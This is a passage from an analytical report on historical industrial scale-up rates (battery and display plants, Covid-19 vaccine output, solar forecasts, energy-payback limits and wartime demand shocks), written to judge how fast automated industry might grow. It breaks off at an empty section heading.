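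China's build-out of large-glass plants relied more on building new sites. BOE, a Chinese display maker, broke ground in Hefei in December 2015 on a plant for sheets of 9.9 square metres. The plant produced its first panels two years later, began volume production in early 2018 and took roughly another year to reach its planned 120,000 sheets a month. At that volume, it can process about 14 million square metres of glass a year. CSOT, a subsidiary of the television maker TCL, also took about two years to build a similar plant in Shenzhen. Both plants took longer to reach first output than the fastest car and battery plants in China.

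By early 2021, China had five plants of this size, owned by three groups, up from one about three years earlier. That increase overstates overall growth because it leaves out all the older plants that used smaller sheets. It is better evidence of how many such projects can overlap. The builders started new plants before earlier ones were finished, and they obtained specialised equipment for several at once.

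Local governments put up much of the capital, which let companies build on a scale that private investors might have refused to fund. A few suppliers made the machines, including Nikon and Canon of Japan, which made the equipment that projects circuit patterns onto the glass. Machine deliveries probably limited how fast any one plant could expand. But demand for television screens seems to have been the tighter limit on the industry as a whole, since companies stopped opening plants of this size once they could supply the market.

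Television panel prices fell by more than half between mid-2021 and autumn 2022, when the pandemic surge in sales ended and left the new Chinese plants short of orders. Samsung Display stopped making liquid crystal panels in 2022. Sharp ended television panel production at Sakai in 2024, and LG Display sold its large plant in Guangzhou to CSOT. World capacity grew by less than China added, because some of the new plants replaced older ones in Korea and Japan.

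### The growth rates compared

The table includes the aircraft figure for comparison. The constraints are judgements from the evidence above, not measurements.

| Industry | Period | Measure | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Binding constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries, world | 2022 | Nameplate capacity | 1.72 | 15 months | Unclear; lithium was scarce |
| Batteries, world | End 2021 to end 2025 | Nameplate capacity | about 1.45 | 22 months | Demand, from 2023 |
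| Batteries, world | 2023 | Output | 1.45 | 22 months | Demand |
| Batteries, world | 2020–25 | Deployment | 1.43 | 23 months | Demand; materials around 2022 |
| Batteries, world | 2010–20 | Demand | at most 1.32 | at least 30 months | Demand |
| EV batteries only | 2010–20 | Deployment | 1.70 | 16 months | Demand, largely created by subsidy |
| CATL | 2020–24 | Output (rounded) | nearly 1.8 | about 14 months | Own capacity in 2021, then demand |
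| Batteries, US | 2022–24 | Nameplate capacity | 1.41 | 24 months | Subsidy, skilled crews and yield |
| Displays | 2002–09 | Area of largest sheet, not capacity | about 1.33 | 29 months | Size of glass and machines |
| Displays, China | 2018–21 | Glass-area capacity | not established | not established | Probably finance, then demand |
| Aircraft, US | 1939–44 | Output | 1.75 | 15 months | Not assessed; relied on conversion |

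## How fast vaccine production grew in the Covid-19 emergency

In early 2021 the makers of Covid-19 vaccines very nearly had a buyer for everything they could make, something battery makers have never had. Some governments had started paying them to expand before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. World output then more than quadrupled in seven months. But most of the growth that researchers have traced happened in existing buildings, so the episode is a weaker guide to how fast factories can be multiplied than its speed suggests.

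The best-documented cases are the mRNA vaccines of Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. An mRNA vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, so that the immune system learns to recognise the virus. Companies often make a vaccine in one plant and bottle it in another (Bown and Bollyky, 2021, *How COVID-19 vaccine supply chains emerged in the midst of a pandemic*). The first plant produces the active ingredient in bulk, called the drug substance. The second puts the vaccine into vials, then caps, labels and packs them, a step called fill and finish.

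mRNA also has to be mixed with four kinds of lipid, or fatty molecule, which enclose it in tiny particles. *Resources, Production Scales and Time Required for Producing RNA Vaccines* counts this mixing as part of drug substance production and identifies it as the bottleneck.

### Doses made in 2020 and 2021

| Maker | Period | Doses | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 2020 | about 50 million | |
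| Pfizer-BioNTech | Launch to 6 May 2021 | over 450 million | about 100 million |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | Rest of 2021 | about 2.2 billion (calculated) | about 280 million |
| Moderna | 2020 | about 20 million | |
| Moderna | January–March 2021 | 103 million (calculated) | 34 million |
| Moderna | April–June 2021 | 199 million | 66 million |
| Moderna | July–September 2021 | 208 million | 69 million |
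| Moderna | October–December 2021 | 297 million | 99 million |

The 2020 figures come from *Synthetic Messenger RNA-Based Vaccines*. BioNTech (2021) reported the doses supplied by 6 May, and BioNTech (2022) reported about 2.6 billion delivered in all of 2021. For Moderna, Fierce Pharma's *Shipping delays, supply chain expansions ding Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine business* (2021) gives the second and third quarters, and Drug Discovery and Development gives the fourth. The first-quarter figure is the 510 million doses that Pharmaceutical Processing World (2021) reported for the first nine months, minus the second and third quarters. The four quarters add up to the 807 million doses that Moderna (2022) reported for the year.

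These figures are mostly for deliveries, which can differ from production. Moderna's deliveries barely rose in the third quarter, partly because more doses went abroad and took longer to arrive. Pfizer and BioNTech made about 3 billion doses by the end of 2021 (King 2024, *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*), somewhat more than they delivered.

Manufacturers produced 344 million doses of all Covid-19 vaccines combined in February 2021, according to Science Feedback's *COVID-19 vaccine manufacturers produced more than 11 billion doses in 2021*. The later figures come from monthly bulletins by the Global Commission for Post-Pandemic Policy. *COVID-19 vaccine production, to April 26 2021* (2021) implies a rate of about 420 million doses a month in April. Output was nearly 1.58 billion doses in September, 25% more than in August (*COVID-19 vaccine production, to September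 30th, 2021*, 2021). It dipped in the autumn and was 1.59 billion in December (*COVID-19 vaccine production, to January 31st 2022*, 2022).

Manufacturers made 11.2 billion Covid-19 vaccine doses in 2021 according to Richter (2022), or more than 12 billion according to Science Feedback. They had made about 2.2 billion by the end of May, according to IFPMA (2021), the drug industry's international trade body, so about four-fifths of the year's doses came in the last seven months.

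Pfizer and BioNTech supplied much more vaccine than they had expected. In spring 2020, BioNTech (2020) hoped to supply millions of doses that year and hundreds of millions in 2021. The industry as a whole fell far short of its targets for 2021, which Evenett and Linley (2021) added up to 22 billion doses in *How Much Vaccine Will Be Produced This Year*. They themselves forecast 11.1 billion in May, using a model from the data firm Airfinity that tracked each plant separately and assumed that a plant usually needs three to four months to reach capacity. Their forecast was close to the actual total for the year, although output rose earlier than the model predicted.

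### The problem of a base near zero

Plants in the European Union made 7.8 million doses in January 2021, 13.4 million in February and 114.7 million in March. March output was more than eight times February's, but several plants had just started up, so the increase doesn't show that the EU could multiply its vaccine factories by eight in a month. The rate fell in April.

Annual figures have the same problem. Moderna's output rose about 40-fold between 2020 and 2021, from 20 million doses to 807 million. If it had made 10 million in 2020, the multiplier would have been about 80, even with the same plants and output in 2021. Growth rates divide by the starting quantity, so when that is close to zero, the result depends mostly on how many doses the company happened to finish before New Year.

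The time to reach a given volume varies less. Pfizer and BioNTech were supplying about 100 million doses a month in early 2021, roughly a year after they announced their partnership in March 2020. Moderna reached that rate in the last quarter of 2021, about 18 months after it signed its manufacturing contract with Lonza, a Swiss company that makes drugs for other firms. Both periods include clinical trials, but the companies were setting up production while the trials ran.

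Growth can also be measured only from the point when output became substantial. In February 2021, the world was making about a fifth as many doses as it would at its peak. Output rose 4.6-fold from then to September, doubling every 3.2 months. Judging by the averages in the table, Pfizer-BioNTech's deliveries doubled about every four months. Moderna's doubled about every six months between the first quarter and the last.

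These rates are far higher than any in batteries or displays, though they lasted a very short time. A doubling time of 3.2 months would mean almost 14-fold growth in a year, but world output stopped rising in September, after little more than two doublings.

### New factories and other sources of growth

King writes that there was no time to build new plants, so companies adapted existing ones. Large open rooms helped because workers could quickly assemble new equipment in them. Pfizer made its first doses in a chain of plants, most of which it or BioNTech already owned. BioNTech also bought a plant from Novartis in Marburg, Germany, and had it running by February 2021. When BioNTech announced a new plant in Singapore in May 2021, it did not expect production there until 2023. Moderna planned a new plant in Africa to make up to 500 million doses a year, but conceded in *Our Global Commitment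 to Vaccine Access* (2021) that it would "take longer to deliver".

As with car factories, conversion took capacity from other products. Catalent, a contract manufacturer, had to tell the drug company Horizon to find another plant to bottle its treatment for thyroid eye disease. In Germany, two companies gave up bottling capacity they had booked at IDT Biologika.

Moderna had only a small plant of its own, so it relied on new production lines at Lonza. The two companies signed their contract on 1 May 2020, and Lonza's site in New Hampshire began large-scale production before the end of the year. By early January 2021, the first of three lines in Visp, Switzerland, was days from starting. Each Visp line cost about $80 million, and the three together were meant to make 300 million doses a year.

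The Lonza lines are the episode's best evidence about replication. In eight months, Lonza installed new equipment to make a known product, and the dates and costs are public. But Lonza was an operating company copying production lines inside its own sites, which is easier than copying a whole factory. The equipment was also small. *Synthetic Messenger RNA-Based Vaccines* estimates that a billion Pfizer-BioNTech doses need only 30 kilograms of mRNA, made in at least 6,000 litres of liquid.

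King reports that Pfizer overcame even the lipid bottleneck by running many small mixers in parallel, because it had no time to develop a larger one. This approach works when each machine is cheap and its output doesn't depend on the others.

Pfizer also got much more out of the plants it had. In its *Written Testimony* (2021) to the US Congress, the company expected its US supply to rise from 4 or 5 million doses a week in early February to more than 13 million by mid-March. It listed several causes:

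- batches twice as large
- higher yields per batch
- shorter cycle times
- faster laboratory tests
- approval to count six doses in each vial, where the label had previously allowed five
- new production lines in Kansas and two more contract manufacturers

Nobody appears to have published a breakdown of the planned 2.6-fold to 3.25-fold increase, but a rough one is possible. Doubling the batch size and adding a sixth dose to each vial would together multiply output by 2.4. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, those two changes account for between three-quarters and nine-tenths of the planned increase, so new lines and contractors would contribute little. The estimate is too high if some plants were already using the larger batches or the new label in early February.

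Pfizer cut the time it needed to make the vaccine from 110 days to 60, according to ContagionLive. This brought doses forward by about seven weeks, but it would permanently raise the number of batches a plant could make only if the longer process had been tying up scarce equipment. A finished batch waiting for a test result ties up very little equipment.

Makers can also get more doses from the same amount of drug substance by putting less in each dose. *Pandemic-response adenoviral vector and RNA vaccine manufacturing* identifies this as the most effective way to increase mRNA vaccine output. A billion Moderna doses needed 100 kilograms of mRNA, more than three times as much as a billion Pfizer-BioNTech doses. Dose counts are therefore a poor way to compare the two companies' factory capacity.

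Extra sites and lines must have mattered more in 2021 as a whole than in Pfizer's six weeks. Bown and Bollyky traced six vaccines to nearly 100 facilities, most of them existing plants. Newly built plants probably contributed only a small share of the doses. Much less is known about China, which was the largest producer for much of the year. King leaves the Chinese vaccines out of his plant-by-plant review because their makers published too little. If China built many new vaccine plants in 2020, this account understates how much replication there was.

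### Public money and priority orders

Economists had a standard argument for paying companies to build vaccine production capacity before approval. A company that builds this early loses its investment if the vaccine fails, while most of the benefit of having a successful vaccine sooner goes to the public. Without such payments, companies would therefore build too little and too late. Bown (2022) uses this kind of market failure to analyse US policy.

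The US programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $1 billion each to six vaccine developers, starting in July 2020, before the first results from large trials came in November. Officials called this at-risk investment. By July 2021, the government had spent more than $3 billion on vaccines that the US regulator had not approved.

Lonza's two sites give a rough test of what US government funding achieved. It helped pay for the New Hampshire lines, while the Swiss lines apparently had no such subsidy. Bown and Bollyky attribute the later start in Switzerland to this difference, but the delay was probably only a few months.

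Once the vaccine was shown to work, money was not much of an obstacle to expanding production. Moderna's sales in 2021 averaged about $22 a dose. At that price, a line in Visp running at full capacity would have produced $80 million worth of vaccine, as much as the line cost, in about two weeks. Other companies in the supply chain took part of that revenue, but the incentive to add lines was still very strong.

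Production growth also depended on orders. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume before the pandemic, delivered far less than it had promised. Its chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, first blamed US limits on exports of materials, although the institute's imports from US suppliers had risen. He later said he hadn't expanded earlier because "there were no orders".

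The US government also used the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, 18 contracts had this priority. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw plant expansions, officials sped up visas for technicians, and 16 defence staff filled temporary quality-control jobs in factories.

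Pfizer's experience suggests that priority helped the companies that had it. Pfizer's first US contract lacked priority, and in mid-December 2020 its chief executive warned of "critical supply limitations". Its second contract, signed a week later, had priority. By late February, a Pfizer executive told Congress that the company was seeing no shortages of raw materials (Medical Xpress, 2021). Meanwhile, makers in India and Europe complained that they couldn't get US supplies. Priority orders reallocate supplies between factories without producing more.

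Producing more filters would have required investment in the suppliers, but the US put far more money into vials, syringes and injectors. Bown and Bollyky's list of contracts includes about $1.1 billion for those products, over half of it a loan to one company. The two suppliers of bags, filters and similar production inputs on the list received $44 million, and the filter maker got its share only in April 2021. Bown considers whether governments should have subsidised more input capacity.

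The early spending kept the United States ahead of the European Union only briefly. In February 2021, EU plants made fewer doses than Pfizer alone supplied to US buyers. In October, they made 369 million doses, compared with 80 million made in the United States, according to *COVID-19 vaccine production, to October 31st, 2021* (2021), another of the commission's bulletins.

Growth rates for Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna also reflect a selection effect, because they describe two successful vaccines out of many. According to Perna (2021), Warp Speed chose vaccines partly because their developers could show they would be able to make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. Regulators had authorised 32 Covid-19 vaccines worldwide by the end of 2021, and King finds that only five arrived in large enough quantities to make much difference. The German company CureVac lined up seven plants to make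 its mRNA, planning for 300 million doses in 2021, but its vaccine performed badly in trials.

### What held output back

Lipids for mRNA vaccines came from a few specialised firms, which had never had to supply so much. Pfizer asked the US government for better access to about nine products, including lipids, and began making some lipids itself. It also ran short of special filters and found a way to recycle them. Plants that used disposable plastic bags inside their reactors also needed a steady supply of bags. The head of IFPMA warned that a simple interruption could set output back by weeks or months.

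Lonza was short of trained staff to run its new lines in Switzerland. Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said in spring 2021, "The bottleneck right now is people." Lonza tried to borrow specialists from other Swiss companies, and Moderna asked the Swiss government to make work visas easier to get.

Every batch also had to pass quality tests before release. At a new plant, bottling cannot start until the first batch of drug substance has been made and tested, so the delay comes when a company is trying to expand.

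The worst failure was at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, which had received a $628 million US government contract in May 2020. The plant made drug substance for both AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, and the two vaccines contaminated each other. Emergent had to discard 75 million doses, and production stopped for months. Johnson & Johnson cut its 2021 target from a billion doses to between 500 and 600 million. Like Northvolt in batteries, Emergent had money and customers but could not make its product reliably.

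Novavax had a related problem when it tried to transfer its process to factories in several countries at once, and yield and purity varied between them. It did not win international authorisation until December 2021, based on data from the Serum Institute's plant. Copying a process to many sites saves time only if the company already knows how to control that process.

These constraints are hard to rank because companies had reasons to blame their suppliers and, according to Bown and Bollyky, nobody knows exactly which shortages occurred or which customers lost their place in the queue. In May 2021, Evenett and Linley knew of no evidence that shortages threatened the expansion as a whole. World output roughly tripled between April and August, so they seem to have been right. Some plants lost weeks or months, but others grew quickly enough to make up for it.

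### After demand fell

Chinese output fell by 40% in October 2021 as the country's vaccination campaign slowed. It recovered to 666 million doses in December, then fell to 45 million in January 2022. World output more than halved that month, from 1.59 billion doses to 730 million. In September 2021, the industry had forecast in *Momentum of COVID-19 vaccine manufacturing scale up sufficient for step change* (2021) that the world would have made over 24 billion doses by June 2022, and that supply would probably exceed demand by then. By February 2022, some customers were asking makers to halt deliveries, according to *Getting the World Vaccinated Against COVID-19* (2022) by EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade body.

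Most of the plants still existed when output fell, so the drop shows how much capacity had lost its buyers but is a poor guide to how much companies later closed or converted. Because output fell, it is also unclear whether input suppliers could have supported several more doublings. Lipids might well have become a tighter limit. *Engineering mRNA‐LNP Medicines for the Ageing Brain*, a 2026 review, still describes a limited pool of suppliers as a constraint on mRNA production, although investment by contract manufacturers since the pandemic has begun to ease it.

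## Whether the fastest observed rate is an upper limit

The record contains no evidence that the battery, display or vaccine industries ever grew as fast as anyone could build factories. Demand was usually the tighter limit, and no shortage of materials or staff held back a whole industry for long.

Solar power is a more recent example. *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (Øvrebø, 2026) reports that the IEA expects the world to install 547 gigawatts of solar panels in 2026, down from 634 in 2025, which would be the first fall in more than a decade. The main cause is a Chinese reform that makes solar and wind producers sell their power on the open market, at much lower prices. The IEA's *Renewables' global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* cut the forecast for renewables in the United States by almost half because of an early end to tax credits, new import restrictions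 and fewer permits on federal land. None of these causes concerns how fast companies can make panels.

When growth stops for lack of buyers, the observed rate shows that an industry can grow at least that fast, but not how much faster it could have grown. This is similar to what statisticians call a censored observation, such as the lifespan of a patient who is still alive when a study ends. Even with more buyers, however, the industry might soon have hit another constraint, as battery makers probably would have with lithium in 2022.

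### The maximum of a small sample

Even without censoring, the fastest of a few observed growth rates is a poor guide to the fastest possible rate. Suppose that *n* past industries and one new one are alike in everything that affects growth, so that each is equally likely to be the fastest. The new one then has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of breaking the record, which is one in six with five past industries and one in eleven with ten. The formula doesn't apply to automated industry, which would differ from every past case, but the record would be a weak limit even for an ordinary new industry.

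Adding cases can raise the maximum but never lower it. World battery capacity grew by a factor of 1.72 in its best year. If the forecaster also counts wartime production of US fighter planes, the maximum rises to 2.8. Counting single companies raises it to about 3, because CATL tripled its output in 2021. Counting periods shorter than a year raises it to almost 14, from seven months of vaccine production. The "fastest observed rate" therefore depends heavily on how small a producer and how short a period the forecaster counts.

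Latecomers can also learn from pioneers. *Growth dynamics of energy technologies* (Wilson, 2010) gives the example of cars. Ownership in the United States took over 100 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its estimated final level. In Japan, where mass sales began in the 1950s, the same climb took less than 20 years, although it ended at far fewer cars per person. Treating the American pace as a limit in 1950 would have underestimated Japan's by a factor of at least five.

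### Forecasts of solar growth

Experts have repeatedly expected solar power to level off, but it has kept growing. In 2011, the IEA's main scenario had solar generation rising from 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, or 15% a year, according to pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011). By the end of 2025, the world had 2.96 terawatts of panels, according to *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) from the IEA's solar research programme, PVPS. Even if those panels averaged only a tenth of their rated power, they would generate about 2,600 TWh a year, three and a half times what the scenario projected for a decade later.

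The agency's 2015 scenario was further off. It kept annual installations below their 2013 level until at least 2035, according to the Energy Watch Group analysis in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. The world installed a little under 40 GW in 2013 and, by IEA PVPS's count, about 690 GW in 2025. The IEA's own count for 2025 is somewhat lower. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes researcher Auke Hoekstra's graph of successive IEA forecasts. Each year, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations and then projected that they would stay flat.

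The agency's main scenario included only policies that governments had already announced, but even its most progressive scenarios were far too low, according to pv magazine's *IEA’s World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025). Commercial forecasters made the same mistake. In 2019, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to peak at 120 to 125 GW through 2024, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. The industry passed that level in 2020 and installed about 600 GW in 2024.

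Some energy models have included caps on how fast a technology can spread and how cheap it can get. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, explain that the caps keep the models from installing a technology implausibly fast, since deployment lowers its cost and lower costs lead to more deployment. It is hard to know where the caps should be, and Way and colleagues conclude that modellers made them much too strict. In 2,905 projections, the cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and in none did it fall by as much as 6%. It actually fell by 15% a year, or about 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

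Wilson had already found signs of this in 2010, when he compared scenarios from another widely used model with the history of energy technologies. Low-carbon technologies generally grew more slowly in the scenarios than energy technologies had grown in the past, even though the growth in the scenarios had seemed extremely fast. He thought the most likely explanation was that the model's settings were too cautious.

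These failures are good evidence against limits that experts set by judgement, but much weaker evidence that industries exceed their own fastest past growth rates. The forecasters went wrong by expecting solar power to grow more slowly than it already had. According to Way and colleagues, solar generation grew by an average of 44% a year for 30 years. Annual installations grew by only about 27% a year from 2013 to 2025, so a forecaster who had used solar's own past rate as an upper limit would not have been proved wrong.

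Forecasters can also be too optimistic. As late as August 2026, the research firm BloombergNEF expected the world to install 649 GW of solar panels that year, but by November it had cut its forecast to 556 GW, Øvrebø reports.

### How a small industry draws on a large economy

The record might also overstate how fast all of industry could grow at once. Every industry in it was small compared with the economy around it, and could buy steel, machine tools, electricity and construction from much larger suppliers.

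Suppose an economy has 1,000 machines, which can make 300 new ones a year if they make nothing else, so the economy as a whole can grow by at most 30% a year. An industry that owns one machine can still double in a year by buying one of the 300. A forecaster could learn almost nothing about the 30% limit from that industry's growth rate.

This advantage eventually runs out, and it does so suddenly. If an industry starts with 0.1% of a country's investment and its needs double every year, it uses 3.2% after five years and 12.8% after seven. An analyst who studied those seven years would record a doubling time of 12 months and see little sign of a limit. But after nine years the industry uses just over half of all investment, and after ten it needs 102%.

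Growth in the rest of the economy barely prolongs the doubling. If total investment rises by 3% a year, the industry can keep doubling for about five more months. A country that invests a fifth of its output could add only a little over two years by giving up consumption and investing all of it, even if restaurants and clothing factories could switch to making machines. After that, the industry can grow only as fast as the economy that supplies it.

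Battery makers' investment grew by 60% in 2023, to $110 billion. That was about 0.4% of all the world's investment, assuming a world total of roughly $27 trillion. If battery investment had kept growing at 60% a year, it would have reached that total in less than 12 years.

The battery record already shows this effect, as EV batteries grew much faster in the 2010s than the larger industry they drew on. Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2012) found something similar over longer periods in energy technologies, where larger expansions of capacity consistently took longer. Growth that slows as an industry becomes a larger part of the economy would produce this pattern, but so would saturated markets.

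### The fastest feasible growth model

Some energy researchers argue that fast growth must slow well before a market is full. *Commentary on 'the interplay of the innovation cycle, build time, lifetime'* (Jewell, 2024) reviews one such model, the "fastest feasible growth" model that Lopes Cardozo and Ward developed in a study of nuclear fusion. It describes a forced transition, in which society buys as much of a new technology as industry can supply. Capacity grows exponentially at first, while companies build factories, supply chains and a trained workforce. It then grows by the same amount each year until it reaches its final level.

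The lifetime of the equipment determines when growth becomes linear. Suppose the world eventually wants 1,000 power plants, each lasting 25 years. Once all of them are running, builders will need to replace 40 a year. Any crews and factories beyond those needed for that rate would eventually sit idle, so the model caps construction at 40 plants a year. If the number of plants doubles every two years, builders reach that rate when about 115 are running. Getting from 115 to 1,000 takes another 25 years.

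In general, exponential growth ends when capacity reaches this share of its final level:

share = doubling time ÷ (lifetime × ln 2)

If the plants lasted only three years, builders would have to replace 333 a year, and growth could stay exponential until about 960 plants were running. Smartphone sales followed roughly this path, because people replace their phones every few years.

The model adds an economic reason for growth to slow even when demand and money are unlimited, but Lopes Cardozo and Ward stress that it isn't a law of nature. A war economy could grow faster if it accepted overcapacity afterwards. In *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal*, Le Bihan, Lapi and Halloy (2025) calculate that when companies install equipment quickly compared with its lifetime, production booms, then collapses, and recovers only when the first generation wears out. Their example is nuclear power,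 where construction peaked and then fell sharply.

Jewell asks whether any technology has grown faster than the model allows, and notes that the model assumes a market of fixed size. This assumption is the main problem for an industrial explosion. Growth would have no final level until the economy ran short of land or resources, so machine builders could finish one job and then build more machine builders.

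Solar power has been a difficult test for the model. Lopes Cardozo and Ward estimated that solar growth became linear in 2016, though they noted that the data also fit slowing exponential growth. Jewell thought the switch had most likely happened. If so, annual installations should have stayed near their 2016 level of about 75 GW, but by 2025 they were nine times as high. According to Øvrebø, the IEA now expects 632 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. The linear phase may have begun about a decade later than estimated, but the IEA also wrongly forecast flat installations in 2015.

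A similar dispute took place before the model appeared. Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh had described the exponential and linear phases as a general pattern in energy history. The climate researcher Glen Peters objected that there was probably no physical reason why renewables could not supply all energy. "The only limit is the one in our heads," he wrote. Shell's *Can renewable deployment be exponential* (2020) quotes this passage and replies that the question was how long it would take, not what share renewables would finally reach. Peters's point still applies to the speed, because a recurring pattern in past growth isn't necessarily a physical limit.

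### Limits from biology

An upper limit on growth that applied regardless of demand would have to come from production itself. According to *An age structured demographic theory of technological change* (2013), reinvestment and build time set the fastest growth of an industry with no competitors and unlimited buyers, much as they do for a self-reproducing system. Estimating a lasting limit therefore requires some idea of how far reinvestment and build time could improve.

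In a note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar try to find such a limit in biology by looking at fruit flies and rats. They set aside bacteria, which can double in hours, because such simple organisms may be unable to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, but they are physically weak and their behaviour is basic, so Davidson and Hadshar add rats, which double in six weeks, as a more cautious comparison.

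These animals prove only that such speeds are possible, and like a small industry, they grow on inputs they did not have to produce. Fruit flies double in days on fruit that a tree took months to grow, and rats multiply fastest next to a full grain store. Self-reproducing industry would have to make its own steel and electricity, so six weeks may be too fast even as an example of what a complete system could do.

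### Limits from energy payback

Binder's calculation for solar power does include the supply of one essential input, energy. It uses the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If that time is 100 days, an economy that runs on such systems can't grow faster than 1% a day, even if nothing else limits its growth.

Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mainly because manufacturers build them to last for decades. Binder instead imagines a panel designed to reproduce quickly. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two very thin layers of perovskite, a light-absorbing crystal. Robots would roll it out on the ground and staple it down, and it would last a year. Each square metre would take about 4.1 megajoules to make. In a sunny place it would deliver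 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in 1.2 days.

A working power system also needs cables, converters and usually storage. With iron-air batteries and a power line 1,000 kilometres long, the payback time rises to 10.4 days. The factories that make these parts take energy to build as well. In a fast-growing economy most factories are young, so they have had little time to spread that energy cost over their output. For this design, the daily growth rate *λ* can be no higher than the solution of

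10.4*λ* + 154*λ*² = 1

where the first term covers the power system and the second the factories. The solution is about 0.054 a day, which means doubling in 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials and build the factories lengthens this to 16 days.

Binder calculates the same bounds for four designs, all in days:

| Design | Energy payback without factories | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
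|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

The calculation assumes abundant robot labour. It also assumes, based on estimates Binder obtained from the AI model Claude, that most factories take two or three weeks to build and those that run hottest take up to five. Nobody yet makes the perovskite cells on a large scale. One battery catalyst would have to last a year, but tests have shown only that it lasts hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium, which the cells contain, would run out at about 100 terawatts, only a few doublings above the world's present power use.

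The result is less sensitive to some other assumptions. If the factories needed as much capital as today's do, the 13-day figure would rise to 32 days. With a 12-day transport delay at every link in the supply chain, all four designs could still double within about a month.

These are strict upper limits only for an economy that runs on these designs. Including more industries could only lower the estimate of how fast such an economy grows. A better power system could raise the limit, and Binder can't rule out doubling in several days with advanced nanotechnology.

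Binder thinks vehicles, robots and silicon chips could plausibly slow growth more than energy would. He expects mining and smelting to keep up, but is less sure about these products, which need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He also finds them harder to analyse from first principles.

The problem is partly visible in his own figures. The solar design needs a plant that makes silicon switches for the power converters. That plant would take about 150 days to process as much energy, counting the energy in its materials, as went into building it. An aluminium smelting cell would take 16 days. The switches are also far simpler than the chips from a leading-edge fab.

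### What kind of bound the record supplies

The energy limits are too loose to settle most disagreements about an industrial explosion. In its fastest year, world battery capacity grew at a rate that would double it in 15 months, 20 to 50 times slower than Binder's bounds allow. Automated industry that doubled every six months would grow much faster than anything in the battery record, but it would not exceed any physical limit that anyone has calculated.

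Battery makers grew by about 70% in a year and might have grown faster with more demand. That rate is a lower limit on how fast an industry can grow, but only if it can draw on a much larger economy. The factory record gives no strict limit in either direction for all of industry growing at once, because weak demand slowed past growth, outside suppliers sped it up, and nobody has measured which effect was larger.

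A ceiling is easier to defend if it applies only under current conditions. If people kept building plants at today's speed, with today's machines and human crews, it would be very surprising for all of industry to grow by 70% a year. World battery capacity grew that fast in only one year from 2022 to 2025, and battery makers had the rest of the economy to supply them. Anyone who forecasts faster growth for automated industry should be able to say which of those conditions will change, and by how much.

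## Forming a starting estimate from past scale-ups

Past growth rates can still give a starting estimate if the forecaster states which cases they used and how much weight they gave each one. Two studies have done this, one for robots and one for hydrogen-making equipment.

### Growth before and after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière wanted to know how fast robot production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They looked for earlier demand shocks, meaning sudden jumps in what buyers or governments would pay for, and compared the annual multiplier of production before and after each one. The other columns are calculated from their multipliers, and doubling times are in months.

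| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | After ÷ before | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 37 | 8.1 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 5.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 30 | 13 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | no growth | 5.4 |
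| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | no growth | 16 |
| World drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 80 | 30 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that, in the most comparable cases, a demand shock multiplies an industry's annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. An industry that was growing by a factor of 1.3 a year would then grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.9, and its doubling time would fall from 32 months to between 8 and 14 months.

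That range covers only four of the six cases, leaving out synthetic rubber at the top and drones at the bottom. Both are arguably special cases. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government funding. The drone row is labelled as first-person-view drones, the small ones that a pilot steers through an on-board camera. But output of those went from workshop production to over 2 million a year, which is hard to reconcile with growth of 32% a year, so the figure may cover a broader category. With all six cases, the factor runs from 1.2 to 4.7, and the industry in the example would double in 5 to 19 months.

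Denain and Rivière expect a shock to shorten the doubling time for production of four-legged robots from the current 10 months to between 5 and 8 months. For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, they expect 10 to 16 months. Applying the factor exactly to their own growth rates gives a wider range for these three, about 8 to 20 months.

The method gives generous forecasts for industries that were barely growing. It predicts that an industry with no growth would double in 11 to 25 months after a shock. This is not absurd, because shells and rubber did start from roughly no growth. But the forecast for a mature industry depends mostly on the factor and very little on the industry's own record.

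### How much of wartime growth came from new factories

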